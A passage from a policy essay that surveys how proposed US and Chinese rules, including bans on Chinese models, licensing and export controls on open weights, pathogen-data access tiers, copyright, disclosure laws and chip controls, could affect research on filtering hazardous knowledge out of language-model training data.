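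The Trump administration has been more cautious. In November it was considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but it had not restricted the models themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would add almost no work for a research group, since it would normally name its tools in its paper anyway.

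Some of the proposals would give researchers more open models to use. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American companies protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Researchers would get stronger models for labelling text, but they would still have to find their training corpus and code elsewhere.

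#### The industry letter

The July letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which opposed prohibiting open weights, came out of the same debate. It had 25 signatories at first, not including OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to The News International's *Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft defend open-weight AI against proposed US bans*. A later count listed more than 70 companies, including Google.

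The signatories accept that open weights carry distinct risks but argue that a ban would drive innovation overseas. Their other main argument, that outsiders can find and fix flaws, is a good reason to let people test a filtered model after release. It is a weaker reason to allow filtering experiments, because these depend on training data and code that many of the signatories don't publish for their own models.

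### Licences for publishing weights

A licensing system would affect researchers more directly if it covered models of any size. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a 2025 paper on the legal risks of such systems, suggests that regulators could borrow from aircraft certification, the staged approval of medicines and nuclear safety rules. It presents licensing as a way to prevent the deployment of dangerous models. Under a system like this, O'Brien and colleagues could probably have trained their 18 models, but they might have needed approval to publish each one, and perhaps each checkpoint. Without that approval, other researchers could have read the results but not tested the models.

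The paper also considers whether the government could classify AI research as secret. Classification could be worse for filtering research than licensing, because it might cover the method and findings as well as the weights.

In the United States, either approach would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The main precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program online. A federal judge ruled that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel found the restrictions on publishing unconstitutional. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling, as SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons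 before* (2026) recounts.

Lawyers disagree about whether the same reasoning protects weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. An article in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to the strongest protection, but acknowledges that this is contestable. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system however it is resolved.

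Some parts of a fully open release may have a stronger claim to protection as speech than others. The training code resembles Bernstein's program, and the corpus consists largely of text that people wrote for other people to read. The weights have the weakest claim. If a court upheld a licensing law for weights alone, a team that was refused a licence could still publish the data, code and recipe. Other researchers could then get around the restriction by training the models again, though this would be expensive.

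### American export controls

Export controls require a licence to send certain technology abroad, and sometimes to give a foreign national access to it within the country. American export regulations have long excluded most technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it also excluded published weights. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

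The exclusion for published models can favour full openness over caution. If a team gives an unfiltered model only to researchers it has approved, the model may not count as published, and the team might need to check whether it can lawfully share it with colleagues abroad. This would matter mainly if the model fell into a controlled category, which is unlikely for a small model trained on public web pages but a more realistic concern for one trained on dangerous biology.

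Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. So far the government's most dramatic use of export controls has been against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide 19 days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

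A filtering project that relied on such a model would have had to stop or find a replacement. O'Brien and colleagues, whose team included researchers at British institutions, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 to prepare test material. Replacing either one halfway through could have made the test questions inconsistent, though it would not have damaged the matched models. A team that labels its corpus with a closed model faces a greater risk, because documents might be labelled by different standards before and after the change. A downloaded model avoids this risk because no one can switch it off remotely.

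### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to a list of those whose export the government bans or restricts. As of 20 November the list was still a proposal, but exporters of the listed technologies already had to register with the commerce ministry, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

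The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains:

- Training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as overall performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

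Core technology includes weights, key checkpoints, source code and methods for improving training, which make up much of a fully open release. A *Deep Ignorance* model would fall far below the thresholds in the compute and size tests. The third test has no minimum size, so a small Chinese model could in theory qualify by ranking highly for safety or training efficiency. The ministries probably don't intend this, since the item is about large models, but the draft doesn't specify which rankings would count.

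#### Restrictions based on training data

Separately, the draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", "whatever their size", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Important data means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the restriction applies to models that also have at least two trillion parameters, but several accounts by lawyers and analysts treat the data test as separate from the size threshold.

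A separate restriction could apply to only one model in a matched pair. For example, a Chinese laboratory might train one model on a corpus that includes restricted pathogen research and another on the same corpus without it. The laboratory might need an export licence for the unfiltered model but not for the filtered one, and outsiders would need both models to check the result.

The draft has two exceptions for important data, described in Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's guide to the changes. One covers data that people can lawfully obtain in public, which would exempt most experiments on public corpora. The other covers models for which important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, this would be

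0.001 × (5.5 × 10¹¹) = 5.5 × 10⁸ tokens

or 550 million. All the WMDP papers with biothreat proxy knowledge come to only about 150 million, judging by the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used to train on them twice. A small but very informative collection could therefore stay under the limit. However, the developer would also have to take security measures, prevent the model from reproducing the data and show that the data had not substantially improved research on core technology in the field.

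#### Effects outside China

The controls would bind Chinese exporters, so EleutherAI and Ai2 could keep publishing models without a Chinese licence. Both could also keep using Chinese models that are already public, because the draft excludes technology in the public domain. That exclusion would not cover a new model before its first release, so a Chinese developer would need some form of permission to release it if the model met one of the tests.

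The ministries propose automatic licences for open-source releases and for research with foreign partners. In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville leaves open whether the system will be little more than paperwork or give the government a new way to control open-source AI. The early signs are mixed. In October, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled a new version of its flagship Qwen model in November without publishing the weights.

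Alibaba may have had commercial reasons too, so its decision doesn't show that the draft has reduced the supply of open models. If other companies follow, researchers everywhere will have fewer strong models to label text with and fewer large filtered models to test.

### Controls on biological data

Rules on data affect these experiments because the training data is what researchers deliberately change. Several biosecurity researchers, including Bloomfield and colleagues in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), want to restrict access to the most sensitive pathogen data. In a tiered system, anyone could download most biological data, but scientists would have to apply for access to the data most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous.

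Such a system would make the unfiltered model harder to train, since only that model needs the restricted data. But tiers would give researchers an agreed list of what to remove. O'Brien and colleagues had to decide for themselves what counted as hazardous, and their filter still removed a lot of harmless text. With official tiers, different teams could filter the same material and compare their results.

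Data controls would also make filtering much harder to undo for an attacker without the restricted sequences. Maiwald and colleagues could undo their filter with few resources because they had the removed proteins. They describe their results as encouraging for data controls, since knowledge of one viral family did not transfer easily to others.

Some protein models look up related sequences while making a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for these models, since a user could supply viral protein sequences without training the model. Restricting access to those sequences would also make this harder.

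#### Why these controls suit proteins better than text

Protein and genome models are trained on records that are already sorted. In the database that Maiwald and colleagues used, each entry is labelled with its source organism. They could remove the entries for proteins of human-infecting viruses, 0.11 per cent of the total, mainly by checking these labels. A database could use such labels to restrict access.

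Facts about virology appear in papers, textbooks, news reports, lecture notes and forum posts, often beside harmless material. A journal might restrict one paper, but other pages would still summarise its findings. A text-based language model can learn from any of these sources, so controls at a few scientific databases would leave most of them untouched. Such controls would be more useful for new experimental results that no one has yet described in public.

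Controls on data would have limited effect, mainly because many sensitive sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained on a 2021 version of their database, and people with old copies will still have them after new rules take effect. Controls would work best for data that laboratories have not yet produced, including measurements of how mutations change a virus.

Research access would also have to cover models. A team might get permission to train on restricted sequences but not to publish the resulting weights, since the weights could help someone who never had the data. Maiwald and colleagues voluntarily withheld their weights and filtered datasets, but they used only public sources and described their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. If the data were restricted, only approved groups could repeat the work.

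### Copyright and disclosure

Copyright creates a problem for open projects that closed companies can partly avoid. Authors can search a public corpus for their own books, but they usually have to sue to find out what is in a secret one. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. An open project must also distribute its training text, and a favourable ruling on training doesn't necessarily give it the right to publish books for other researchers to download.

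A successful copyright claim would hinder repeating past experiments more than running new ones. If a corpus disappears, as part of the Pile did, only people with a copy can exactly repeat the work based on it. But a team can train a new matched pair of models on another corpus, such as one with only openly licensed text. Both models would lack the same copyrighted material, so the comparison would still be fair. If many scientific papers were missing, though, the unfiltered model might know less virology, and filtering would have less to remove.

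Disclosure laws, by contrast, require developers to reveal something about their data. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan US House bill, would have the Federal Trade Commission set requirements for high-impact models. Developers would have to explain where their training data came from and how they trained the models (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*).

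Requiring companies to describe their training data would give filtering researchers only part of what they need. A company might have to reveal that it had removed biology papers, which could help outsiders interpret a low virology score. But researchers would still need the corpus itself to filter it and train models on it.

Courts might strike down the disclosure requirements. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that state laws of this kind may violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak, and they describe California as an early test case. Constitutional arguments could therefore protect both a researcher who wants to publish weights and a company that wants to keep its data secret.

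### Help from closed models and access to processors

Companies can restrict research through their own safeguards, without any law. Kyle O'Brien reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Fable model was flagging some of his work on pretraining. He had no trouble using it to run and monitor training jobs. The safeguards flagged his attempts at ambitious improvements to the training infrastructure, especially when he asked the model to analyse the detailed records of processor activity that engineers use to find wasted time.

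O'Brien could switch to Opus, a less capable Anthropic model, but didn't yet know how much difference that would make. This is one researcher's account of a possible loss of efficiency, not of an experiment he had to abandon. Still, efficiency matters to groups with small budgets. If better infrastructure cut training time by a tenth, it would save about $6,000 on a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and the savings from ten models would pay for one more.

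Safeguards against AI research and against biological weapons could both affect a filtering project, since it involves training language models and sorting papers on dangerous subjects. A company could reduce the problem by verifying researchers and giving them wider access, but the company would decide who qualified.

Researchers also depend on others for processors. O'Brien and colleagues relied partly on donated hardware and on Isambard, a public cluster. Maiwald and colleagues also used Isambard-AI, which the University of Bristol runs with government funding. A donor can withdraw its support, and a public funder can attach conditions, such as a biosecurity review before a team trains an unfiltered model. Such a condition could apply to a model of any size, and it might be a sensible precaution for dangerous data. But it would delay work on harmless substitutes if reviewers treated both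 alike.

American chip controls mostly affect groups outside the United States. A rule issued on 16 November would require a licence to export chips to a data centre that gives companies from China, Russia and about twenty other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit corresponds to about 750 Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 128, about a sixth as many. But the limit applies to the combined access of all such companies at a data centre or group of linked data centres, so a small Chinese firm could lose access because of larger customers.

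The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based in the United States that meet reporting requirements. A university in São Paulo that wanted to buy its own processors for a filtering experiment might have to wait for its supplier to get a licence, even if it planned to train only small models. It could rent computing power abroad instead. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress were pressing to tighten the controls through the year-end defence bill.

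### Would exemptions be enough?

Opponents of restrictions fear that politicians will react to a few powerful models by making all open development harder. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is a government that restricts how the industry develops and favours closed models over open ones. It also distinguishes models released only as weights from those released with data and code. Legislators could easily miss this distinction and put OLMo under the same rules as a commercial model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen.

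Supporters of regulation can reply that careful drafting would prevent this. A licensing law could exempt models below a certain size, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work could allow them for research on isolated computers. The managers of a biological database could approve qualified teams and let them share results, or even models, with each other. China's draft already excludes public technology and offers easier licensing for open-source releases, so even a government that wants tight control can see reasons to make exceptions.

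The reply is convincing for laws that would directly prohibit part of an experiment. So far, little in the American proposals would do that, and explicit exemptions could deal with most of the remaining risk. The exemptions would have to cover both the filtered and unfiltered models, including their tools, data and finished weights.

Exemptions are less useful when researchers lack models, data or processors. They can allow a university to use a strong open-weight model, but they can't make Alibaba publish one, keep a copyrighted corpus online or get a cloud company to donate processors. Paying for public computing or rewarding companies for open releases would do more in these cases.

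Exemptions also do little if officials can act without published rules. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the June order, and the government did not publicly identify a specific threat. The Atlantic Council recommends that the administration set up a clear process and Congress then make it law, because a later administration could undo executive measures. Until then, a research group can lower its risk by keeping local copies of the models, data and code it depends on.
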